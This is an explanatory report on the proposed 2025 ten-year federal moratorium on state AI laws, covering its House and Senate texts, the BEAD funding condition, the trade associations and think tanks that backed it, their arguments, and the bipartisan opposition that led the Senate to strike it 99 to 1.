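# The industry and free-market coalition behind the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

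## The proposed ban on state AI laws and the groups that backed it

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed barring US states and cities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. A coalition of technology trade associations, business groups and free-market organisations lobbied for this moratorium. The House passed it on May 22 as part of President Donald Trump's budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

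Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. This is called federal preemption, and it is express when Congress writes into the law what states may no longer do. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) classifies the moratorium as express preemption. It would have displaced state AI laws without replacing them with federal AI rules.

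Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, so the majority party can pass one alone. The bill must satisfy the Byrd rule, section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act, which bars "extraneous" matter. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable to two of the rule's six tests. One excludes provisions that have no effect on federal spending or revenue, and the other excludes provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, hears both parties on each doubtful provision before the bill reaches the floor. Lawfare explained that senators normally drop whatever she advises against. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, the same number needed to end debate on an ordinary bill.

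### The House text

The ban first appeared on Sunday, May 11, as section 43201 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), a draft that otherwise dealt mostly with auctions of radio spectrum. The committee approved the subtitle by 29 votes to 24 on Wednesday, May 14. *House Commerce Advances $88 Billion Spectrum Auction Plan, Turning Back Amendments* (Casper, 2025) puts the vote at nearly 1 a.m. that day. Frazier and Thierer also give May 14, but *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, from Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, gives May 13. The official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025), shows that the meeting opened at 2 p.m. on May 13 and ended the following afternoon.

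The drafters changed the ban's wording before the floor vote. The May 11 draft barred enforcement of any state law "regulating" AI. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* barred enforcement of laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and it exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty. According to the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would keep laws on child sexual abuse material enforceable. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to strike the ban in the House Rules Committee. The House then passed the whole bill 215 to 214.

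Legislatures could have gone on passing AI laws under section 43201. They could not have enforced them, and neither could cities or counties. The ban reached laws on three kinds of technology:

- An artificial intelligence model: a software component that implements AI and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn defined inputs into outputs.
- An artificial intelligence system: any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI.
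- An automated decision system: any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

The bill took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 federal statute, which the law firm DLA Piper quoted in its analysis. The statute defines AI roughly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. The bill's automated decision category was much broader. It would cover a statistical formula that ranks loan applicants, even one that used no machine learning. Cantwell warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the same definition in the Senate's version could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

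The exceptions took up more of the bill than the ban itself. States could still enforce a law whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline permits, zoning or procurement in ways that help people adopt it. Under a second clause, states could impose substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability, only where federal law already did so or where a generally applicable law, such as one against fraud or discrimination, treated AI the same way as other systems that do a comparable job. A third clause allowed fees and bonds if they were reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and comparable systems.

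The bill joined these three clauses with "and", so read literally, it spared only state laws that satisfied all of them. Frazier and Thierer instead presented them as separate exceptions, any one of which would save a law. Under the literal reading, an ordinary fraud statute would not qualify, because its primary purpose is not to help AI spread. Such a statute might have survived anyway on the ground that it does not "regulate" AI. The bill did not define that verb, and Frazier and Thierer expected that courts, if they found the text ambiguous, might lean towards a narrow reading that preserved state power.

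Cantwell's summary of the state laws at stake listed Colorado's law requiring reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, Utah's requirement that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and the clauses in 17 states' privacy laws that let people opt out of automated profiling. The exception for criminal penalties preserved only part of the state law on some subjects. A prosecutor could still charge someone who spread a sexually explicit deepfake where the state had made that a crime, but by Cantwell's reading the victim could not use a state law allowing her to sue over AI-generated images.

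### The broadband condition

Section 43201 of the House bill, which contained the ban, also granted the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI. Supporters could point to that spending as a connection to the budget, but the money was not tied to the states, and the ban would have applied to them in full even if the department had never spent a dollar. Lawfare judged that any effect on the federal budget was too incidental to pass the Byrd rule.

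Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore replaced the outright ban with a condition on a grant. His June 5 text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), the federal fund of about $42.5 billion for extending internet access, and made a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a memo by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, explains the reasoning. A reconciliation bill may contain a policy requirement if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. A direct order to the states involves no federal spending, but a promise that a state makes in return for a grant can count as a term of that spending.

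To widespread surprise, the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision on Saturday, June 21. Marx (2025) noted in *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* that the provision now needed only a simple majority.

Cruz and Cantwell then disagreed over how much money the condition covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that Cruz's original text already let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, take back grants from states that broke the moratorium. Cruz insisted that only the new $500 million, equal to 1.2 per cent of the BEAD fund, was at stake, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called the programme optional. Cantwell argued that it was not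 optional, because the new conditions attached to money obligated under "this section", which she took to mean the entire BEAD statute. NTIA had already committed $42.45 billion to the states, but they had not yet passed it on to the companies that would lay the cable, so in her view all of it could be frozen. Her example was Utah, which was due $317 million and had an AI disclosure law. Even if Utah never applied for the new money, she argued, it would have to certify that it was not enforcing that law before it could pay any contractor.

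Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported on June 26 that the parliamentarian was reviewing the provision again and wanted it rewritten. The next day, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), Senate Democrats announced that she had found the provision compliant so long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. In principle, a state that wanted to keep its AI laws could now decline the new money without affecting its existing broadband grant.

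It was unclear whether the text did this. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a detailed account of the lobbying, the rewritten version protected states that refused the new funds, but a state that accepted any of them would still put its whole BEAD grant at risk. The Daily Signal also said that accepting one new dollar was enough. Arnold and Bullock went further. They thought a court would most likely read the plain text as covering all $42.45 billion, and that the version current on the afternoon of June 30 still had this problem. They also objected to the wording that no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws, because courts had read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private companies sue. An AI developer could then have blocked a state law in court, whatever NTIA decided about the grant. Since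 a right for outsiders to sue is hard to describe as a term of a grant, this too looked like a Byrd rule violation.

Cruz called the issue settled after the June 27 ruling. Three days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that he and Cantwell were still disputing the $42.45 billion in BEAD funding. By then a compromise had cut the moratorium to five years. The amendment striking the moratorium also removed the $500 million, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

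### From a blog post to the White House

Obsolete traced the idea to May 2024, when Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a post for the free-market think tank. The moratorium would pause AI-specific regulation while lawmakers study the technology. In an interview excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer said he had floated the idea in a 2024 paper, with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as his model, but had written none of the language before Congress.

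In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force on AI raised the less drastic possibility of preempting state laws alongside a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte of California, told a technology conference two months later that "We can't preempt something with nothing". He later championed a moratorium that would preempt state laws without setting a federal standard.

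What the companies themselves wanted is on paper, because early in 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Obsolete compared the submissions, and the requests were not the same:

| Submission | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a national framework that would be "purely voluntary" |
| Google | Preemption, with a unified national framework for frontier models (the most capable ones) focused on national security |
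| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | A federal law that overrides state restrictions on model development |
| TechNet, a trade association | A moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, until national standards exist |

OpenAI and Google asked for a national framework, and only TechNet asked for a pause on state laws. TechNet's pause was much narrower than the one in the House bill. It applied only to laws on the development of frontier models and would have ended once there were national standards. Section 43201 of the House bill covered almost any automated scoring tool and ran for ten years whether or not Congress acted. Amazon complained about a "growing patchwork" of state rules without explicitly requesting preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not raise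 the subject.

The submissions show that the industry wanted preemption, but they do not show who turned that into a ten-year ban with no federal rules to replace the state laws. The available accounts of the ban's origin are anonymous. A technology lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that it was a "fluke" that came more from Andreessen Horowitz than from the largest companies, which all wanted it but had feared looking greedy. A political consultant advising opponents of the measure gave a somewhat different account, describing a coordinated effort by technology companies that already faced AI bills in several states and hoped to make other legislatures hesitate. Andreessen Horowitz did not answer Obsolete's request for comment. Its submission supports the claim that it wanted to eliminate state laws on model development, but does not show that it drove this provision.

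### Who backed it, and how

Technology trade associations were the first to support the ban. On May 13, as the House committee met, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) said it was "encouraged" by a proposal that would bring consistency to AI regulation. NetChoice later wrote to the Senate in support of a "temporary pause", as the revised Senate text called the ban. The Consumer Technology Association urged Congress to keep the ban at the full ten years.

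INCOMPAS did the most visible lobbying on behalf of large companies. Its members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, along with smaller data, energy and infrastructure firms. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* relays a June 18 Financial Times report that lobbyists for big technology companies were pressing the Senate for the ten-year ban. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources for the general claim, but INCOMPAS's chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, called the ban "the right policy at the right time for American leadership" on the record. His statement is especially relevant to Microsoft, which had not asked for preemption in its own name.

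A company's membership of an association is weak evidence of what the company itself thinks. Anthropic belongs to TechNet, as do OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) lists Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Apple and Amazon among the members of another association, Chamber of Progress. In August 2025, seven weeks after the Senate vote, that group's director of state government relations, Kouri Marshall, said that lawmakers "should be inviting innovation". Marshall was talking about state legislation, and the remark does not establish that the group campaigned for the moratorium.

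General business groups broadened the coalition. At a House hearing the day before the floor vote, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce called for "a time out" to discuss AI at the federal level. The Chamber and a number of local chambers later endorsed the ten-year moratorium in a joint statement, arguing that small firms could least afford to track many sets of rules. The National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation also supported Cruz.

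Cruz's staff gathered these endorsements on June 27 in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Although the selection is friendly, the statements do not all endorse quite the same thing. The Information Technology Industry Council backed the $500 million programme and a predictable national framework, but its quoted statement does not use the word "moratorium". The retailers wanted a pause but added that there was "much to learn" from states already regulating AI. Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, praised the committee's work and acknowledged that preemption might have to wait for another bill if the parliamentarian objected.

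Americans for Prosperity was among the bluntest of the free-market groups, warning that a patchwork, the backers' word for differing laws across fifty states, would "strangle innovation & crush startups". Club for Growth, which promotes low taxes and light regulation, said California and Colorado should not "regulate AI to death". R Street mainly contributed ideas, through Thierer's original proposal and the explainer he wrote with Frazier. Obsolete reported that Google and Amazon partly fund R Street and that the institute does not publish a full list of donors.

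The Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to Republican governors who doubted the measure. Its head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, had been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission in Trump's first term and became one of the moratorium's most vocal defenders. Obsolete described the institute as backed by the Koch network, which funds many free-market causes. The institute does not disclose its funders, but Chilson told Politico that it had received donations from "Silicon Valley and Austin types". Obsolete pointed out that the institute's reply to the governors did not mention that a state accepting the new grant could endanger its share of the existing $42.5 billion.

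American Edge, an advocacy group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl News that it was spending a seven-figure sum on cable and digital ads for the moratorium. Its ads at the time featured American manufacturers who use AI, one of whom warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

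## The case for pausing state AI laws

The backers made several arguments for the moratorium in their letters and testimony, and most of them used more than one. The arguments are independent. Someone could doubt that state laws help China, for example, and still think that fifty sets of AI rules are wasteful.

### The cost of fifty sets of rules

The moratorium's backers claimed that states were writing AI laws quickly and with little coordination. Companies sell AI products nationally, so each must know the rules wherever it has customers. Learning those rules costs a firm of ten people nearly as much as a firm of ten thousand. The backers concluded that state AI laws would hurt small firms most and protect the largest ones from competition.

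They supported the first premise with a count of bills. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, told a House working group in April that legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024. By June, letters to the Senate, including one from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and well over a hundred local chambers and trade groups, put the figure at more than 1,000. Most bills never become law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives CCIA's later count for 2025 as 1,134 state bills introduced and 131 enacted, or roughly one in nine. Even 131 new laws would be a lot for a company without a lawyer to review.

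Frazier and Thierer asked readers to imagine that only two pending bills passed, one in New York and one in Illinois. Each would have required AI developers to file a separate set of reports and undergo regular outside audits. Thierer also complained that state bills defined terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decision" inconsistently, and that many did not agree on what counted as AI. A firm would have had to work out, state by state, whether a law covered it.

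Seven small-business groups, including U.S. Black Chambers (2025), cited an estimate that California's proposed rules on automated decisions would cost each business between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year. They said that separate laws in every state would amplify such costs "exponentially". California later softened the draft on which the estimate was based. Fifty similar laws would cost at most fifty times as much as one, and less wherever one audit or policy satisfied several states.

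The Chamber also argued that strict state AI laws would affect customers in states that pass none. Companies want to sell one product nationwide, so they will design it to comply with the stricter states, and customers everywhere else will get the restricted version. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, his May 2025 statement to a House subcommittee, Thierer called this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. Thierer (2025) returned to it in September, arguing in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that the idea of states as laboratories for policy fails when one or two large states set the terms for everyone.

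This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about fifty regimes, because a company that builds to the strictest standard follows one set of rules, and its problem is that they are too strict. It has too many rules only where state laws conflict or accumulate so that no single product or report satisfies them all. In December 2026, Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, pointed to one such conflict in online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

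Thierer also quoted Democratic governors. Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's AI law in 2024 while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime". He asked Congress to override it and later endorsed a federal moratorium. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", but in 2026 he signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto. Polis is the more persuasive of the two because he was criticising a law he had signed.

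### Competition with China

Several backers defended the moratorium on national security grounds. They argued that the United States and China are competing for leadership in AI, that the leader will gain economic and military power, and that state regulation slows only the American side. They concluded that Congress should pause state regulation.

The Consumer Technology Association (2025) contrasted China's centralised AI strategy with the American patchwork of state laws and warned senators that "we'll lock ourselves out of the future". The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2025), which represents investors in start-ups, argued that inconsistent state laws would drive capital and talent out of the country.

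Thierer argued from the history of the internet, which Congress chose to regulate lightly in the 1990s. By 2022 the American digital economy had more than $4 trillion in gross output and 8.9 million jobs. He said Europe had "decimated" its technology sector with rules. Even if he is right about Europe, the comparison does not measure how much a disclosure law in Utah slows an AI developer in San Francisco, and neither does any of these letters.

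### Time to write a national rule

The backers also said that waiting would produce better law. They argued that AI is changing fast and legislators do not yet know which harms need new rules, so rules written too early may be wrong. A pause would give Congress time to study the technology and write one national standard. The small-business groups wanted federal policymakers to use the ten years to "gather data, consult stakeholders, assess unintended consequences". NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association also asked for time to develop a national approach.

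In April 2025 Thierer explained why he proposed a pause. He would have preferred comprehensive preemption, but he thought its scope "legally challenging and politically contentious" and was unsure that Congress could agree on a national framework. A moratorium offered a way around that disagreement, but a national framework would still have required Congress to agree. The Chamber said only that Congress could "consider and, as necessary, adopt" national rules, which left open the possibility that it would adopt none.

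### Interstate commerce

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power to regulate trade among the states. Developers train an AI model in one state, run it on computers in others and sell it in all fifty, so a state that regulates the model affects people who never voted for its legislators. Americans for Tax Reform called AI "plainly interstate commerce" and argued that Congress should therefore preempt state regulation of it. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* repeated the phrase after the moratorium's defeat.

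Courts can already strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce substantially outweighs its local benefits. Thierer did not want to wait for the courts, and argued that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role. This is a good argument that Congress has the power to override state AI laws, but whether doing so would be wise depends on the other arguments.

### The laws that would remain

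The backers rejected opponents' warning that the moratorium would leave people unprotected, arguing that fraud, discrimination and the sale of defective products are illegal whether or not the wrongdoer uses AI. States could still have enforced those laws, federal agencies would have kept their powers, and Congress could have passed new AI laws at any time. On this view, the moratorium would have removed only the extra rules that single out AI.

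Frazier and Thierer supported this with statements from officials who were not allies of the industry. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The Massachusetts attorney general had advised in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws already applied to AI. Thierer added that the House had just passed the Take It Down Act, on non-consensual deepfakes, by 409 votes to 2, which suggested that Congress could act on a specific harm when it wanted to.

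Frazier and Thierer advised states to strengthen discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems" that lenders use, rather than write a law about AI discrimination in lending. But the House text restricted state regulation of automated decision systems as well as AI, so the law they recommended might have been unenforceable too. A ban on discrimination in lending by any means, including a human loan officer's judgement, would have been much less likely to be blocked.

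### The Internet Tax Freedom Act and other precedents

The backers' favourite precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) explains what it did. For three years, states and localities could not impose new taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on a customer's monthly bill. They also could not impose two sorts of tax on online sales:

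- Multiple taxes, where two states tax the same purchase and neither gives credit for what the buyer paid the other.
- Discriminatory taxes, where a state charges more on a book from a shop's website than on the same book from its shelves.

Congress extended the pause eight times, once for only 11 days, and made it permanent in February 2016. *Senate pulls the plug on taxing Internet access*, from the National Association of Counties, describes the permanent ban as "air-dropped" into the final text of a trade and customs bill. Neither chamber had voted for it in the bill's original version. The Senate passed the bill by 75 votes to 20, according to The Tax Adviser. The AI moratorium's backers cited the Act as proof that a pause on state action can help a young industry grow. The Act also began as a three-year pause and became permanent, which is relevant to NetChoice's description of the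 AI moratorium as "temporary".

The Act and the moratorium shared a similar principle of equal treatment. The Act let states tax online sales as they taxed other sales, and the moratorium would have let them apply general laws to AI as they did to comparable systems. Courts have had to decide what counts as comparable. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) describes two Illinois cases. In 2013 the state's supreme court struck down a tax-collection duty that fell on retailers with online marketing deals but not on those with similar deals in print or broadcasting. In 2019 a lower court upheld Chicago's 9 per cent tax on streaming. The city taxed jukeboxes differently, but the court did not consider the two alike. AI developers and states would probably have fought over similar comparisons.

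The two measures treated existing law differently. Thirteen states already taxed internet access in 1998, and the Act let them continue. The last of them had until June 2020 to stop. The AI moratorium would have suspended laws already in force.

The main reply to the backers is that the 1998 Act dealt with one defined activity, taxation, while the moratorium would have covered almost any rule about AI in any industry. Frazier and Thierer answered that Congress has cleared away state rules in other fields too:

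| Law | What states could no longer do |
|---|---|
| Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 | Regulate airlines' rates, routes or services |
| Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act of 1994 | Impose economic regulation on trucking companies |
| Telecommunications Act of 1996 | Prohibit any company from providing telecommunications services |

These laws are better precedents than the tax ban because they concern regulation. The airline law is the closest. In a blog post, the Institute for Law & AI, whose lawyers had criticised the moratorium's drafting, accepted that Congress cut federal airline regulation in 1978 and also stopped states from filling the gap. So the lack of federal rules did not make the moratorium unprecedented. According to the institute, the moratorium differed in its scope. Each law in the table covers a single industry, whereas banks, hospitals, employers and schools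 all use AI.

Frazier and Thierer also cited medicines and medical devices, for which the Food and Drug Administration sets federal standards that override differing state ones. This example supports a national AI standard better than it supports a pause on state laws without one.

### Where the backers disagreed

The trade associations mostly saw the pause as a step towards that national standard. NVCA supported a ten-year moratorium "paired with thoughtful, adaptive federal standards", and the Consumer Technology Association wanted a "unified national framework".

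Thierer's original learning period would have limited new federal AI rules as well as state ones. He modeled it partly on a 2004 law that restrained federal regulators from burdening commercial human spaceflight. The House moratorium bound only the states, but Thierer still supported it, and by September 2025 he was open to "light-touch" federal rules on AI safety, such as transparency requirements.

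A week after the Senate vote, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), which rejects AI-specific regulation at every level of government. It calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that legislators cannot define. It quotes the definition in Colorado's law and challenges readers to explain why an ordinary light switch would not meet it. It argues that the law should punish killing or discrimination whatever tool the wrongdoer uses, and that federal AI rules would be no better than state ones and slower to change with experience. The writer had been in the "mushy middle" on whether Congress should preempt the states.

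The article exposes a tension in the trade associations' case. If existing law already deals with the harms of AI, it is unclear why Congress needs ten years to write a national framework. If the country does need a framework, existing law must leave gaps in protection, which would have remained during the pause. The associations could answer that existing law was good enough for the time being, but that depends on a judgement about how soon serious harms will arrive, which they did not defend in their letters.

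### Narrower requests after the defeat

In September 2025 Thierer told the House that Congress could try another moratorium or preempt particular kinds of state law. For the second option, he proposed that only federal bodies oversee the most capable models, and that states lose the power to require AI audits or impact assessments aimed at bias. States would keep their general laws and could still make rules for AI in policing, schools and elections.

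The backers' next joint letter also asked for less than the moratorium. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), dated January 28, had 43 signatories, including CCIA, NetChoice, R Street and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* confirms that Americans for Prosperity led the effort. The signatories asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws for a limited period while it developed a national framework, but they did not say which laws or for how long. The omissions made it easier for a broad group to sign but left the hardest choices to Congress.

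On March 20 the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Four days later, 32 signatories endorsed it in a letter that Independent Women (2026) published. They accepted that states have "an important role" in enforcing their laws on children, fraud and consumer protection. The letter does not contain the words "moratorium" or "preemption". CCIA, R Street and the Competitive Enterprise Institute did not sign, though that alone does not show that they disagreed. Schruers separately welcomed the framework but warned that "an overly restrictive approach" could invite legal challenges.

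By then Congress was considering narrower bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June proposal from Jay Obernolte, who had championed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, which applied only to developers of the largest models. In November Trahan announced a change to floor preemption, under which federal rules would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force.

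Schruers said at a conference in Washington on December 1, 2026, that CCIA wanted "a harmonized national approach". "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, replied that even three years of preemption would be too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. He argued that the federal law could then serve as a common standard, and courts would need to set aside state rules only where they directly conflicted with it.

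Butler's proposal could meet Schruers's test if states saw little reason to go beyond the federal law. But a federal floor would still let them, and if several did, companies would again face different rules in different states.

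## The case against, and why the Senate voted 99 to 1

Opponents of the moratorium included state officials from both parties, bereaved parents, trade unions, right-wing broadcasters and the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company. They disagreed about how much regulation AI needs, but they all objected to Congress stopping the states from acting while doing nothing itself.

### Who opposed it, and why

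Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress in mid-May, days after the House committee approved the ban. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (2025) describes the group as bipartisan. The attorneys general argued that states had become the main regulators of AI because Congress had not acted, and that the bill offered no rules of its own, "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI" (quoted in StateScoop). They also had their own powers to defend, since they enforce most of the laws in question.

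Seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to the moratorium in a letter on June 27. They praised the rest of Trump's bill and shared his wish to beat China in AI. But they wanted to keep laws such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, and they complained that Congress was "burying" the provision "without a thoughtful public debate". Their states also risked losing broadband grants.

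A letter from 260 state lawmakers made similar points, and NASCIO (2025), which represents state chief information officers, sent another on behalf of states, cities and counties. Some legislators replied to the complaint about a patchwork. Eric Lucero, a Minnesota Republican, pointed out in the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules. Dan Knodl, a Wisconsin Republican quoted in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*, said Congress should not "put handcuffs on the laboratories that the states are". Thierer, by contrast, thought one or two large states would end up setting the rules for everyone.

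Child-safety groups argued from particular cases. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). More than 100 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which also cited discrimination, biased medical decisions and sexual deepfakes.

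Some of these groups had interests of their own. The signatories included unions of musicians and actors, whose work AI can imitate. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers who earn their living from injury lawsuits, warned separately that the ban would stop people injured by AI from suing.

Populist conservatives distrusted the companies more than the technology. Many believed that social media firms had stifled speech about COVID-19 and elections, and they did not want the industry to escape regulation on AI. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, went on Steve Bannon's podcast to denounce an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and urged viewers to call their senators. He told the Associated Press that he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Cruz, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and the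 commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected in more measured terms to overriding "legitimate state efforts" with no federal safeguards to replace them. Its statement appears in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list compiled by Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected to the length of the ban and the lack of a federal plan. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes his op-ed, in which he predicted that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that in ten "all bets are off". He thought the moratorium would give the country "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy. His objection leaves room for preemption if Congress first writes adequate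 rules. Anthropic's commercial interest is ambiguous because state AI laws would bind the company but, by the backers' own argument, a large developer can bear the cost of compliance more easily than its smaller rivals.

### The protections at stake

The consumer group Public Citizen counted slightly more than 200 affected measures in its *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium*, which it called preliminary and incomplete. The list includes a North Dakota law that requires a human to review decisions on whether an insurer will cover a treatment, and a Kentucky law that requires government to disclose when it uses AI in decisions that affect someone's life.

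The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Stanford researchers counted 131 state AI regulations since 2016, far fewer than Public Citizen did. CCIA's figure of 131 is a different count, for 2025 alone. Public Citizen's total is higher partly because the group followed the moratorium's broad definitions. Branch's *Stop AI Preemption Fact Sheet*, also for Public Citizen, includes limits on storing facial recognition data and on police use of drones among the protections at risk.

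A simple count also treats every law as equally exposed. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead graded 16 state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them:

| Haykel's rating | State laws |
|---|---|
| Likely | Colorado on algorithmic discrimination; Illinois on AI in hiring and on AI in video interviews; Utah on disclosing AI to consumers; California on labelling AI content and on disclosing training data |
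| Possible | Texas on data privacy; Maine on facial surveillance; New York, Connecticut and Utah on children's use of social media; Wisconsin on AI in political adverts; Virginia on deepfakes; Tennessee on imitating a person's voice or likeness |
| Unlikely | California and New Hampshire on state agencies' own use of AI |

Haykel's organisation opposed the moratorium, yet he rated only six of the 16 laws as likely to be blocked. He thought the two laws on state agencies were probably safe because they did not regulate AI in interstate commerce, but Public Citizen had listed Kentucky's rather similar law as "blocked". Many state AI laws place no duties on companies. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reports that only 26 of the 136 AI laws states enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies.

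Virginia's Synthetic Digital Content Act, enacted in March 2025, illustrates the uncertainty. It makes using a deepfake for fraud or defamation a crime, and it lets the person depicted sue for damages and attorney's fees. If someone circulated a faked video of a shopkeeper confessing to theft, the House text's exemption for criminal penalties would still have let a prosecutor charge that person.

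The shopkeeper's own lawsuit was less secure. The House text allowed civil liability rules for AI only if they treated comparable technology the same way. A court might have had to decide whether Virginia's law also covered fakes made with ordinary editing software, and whether a penalty for spreading a video "regulates" the AI system that produced it. Haykel raised the second question about Wisconsin's law on political adverts and thought it could save such laws. If the shopkeeper had lost on these points, she could still have sued under ordinary defamation law, but without the new act's right to attorney's fees.

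Cruz's Senate text dropped the exemption for criminal penalties, which put the prosecution at risk too. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress, cites a more serious example, a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

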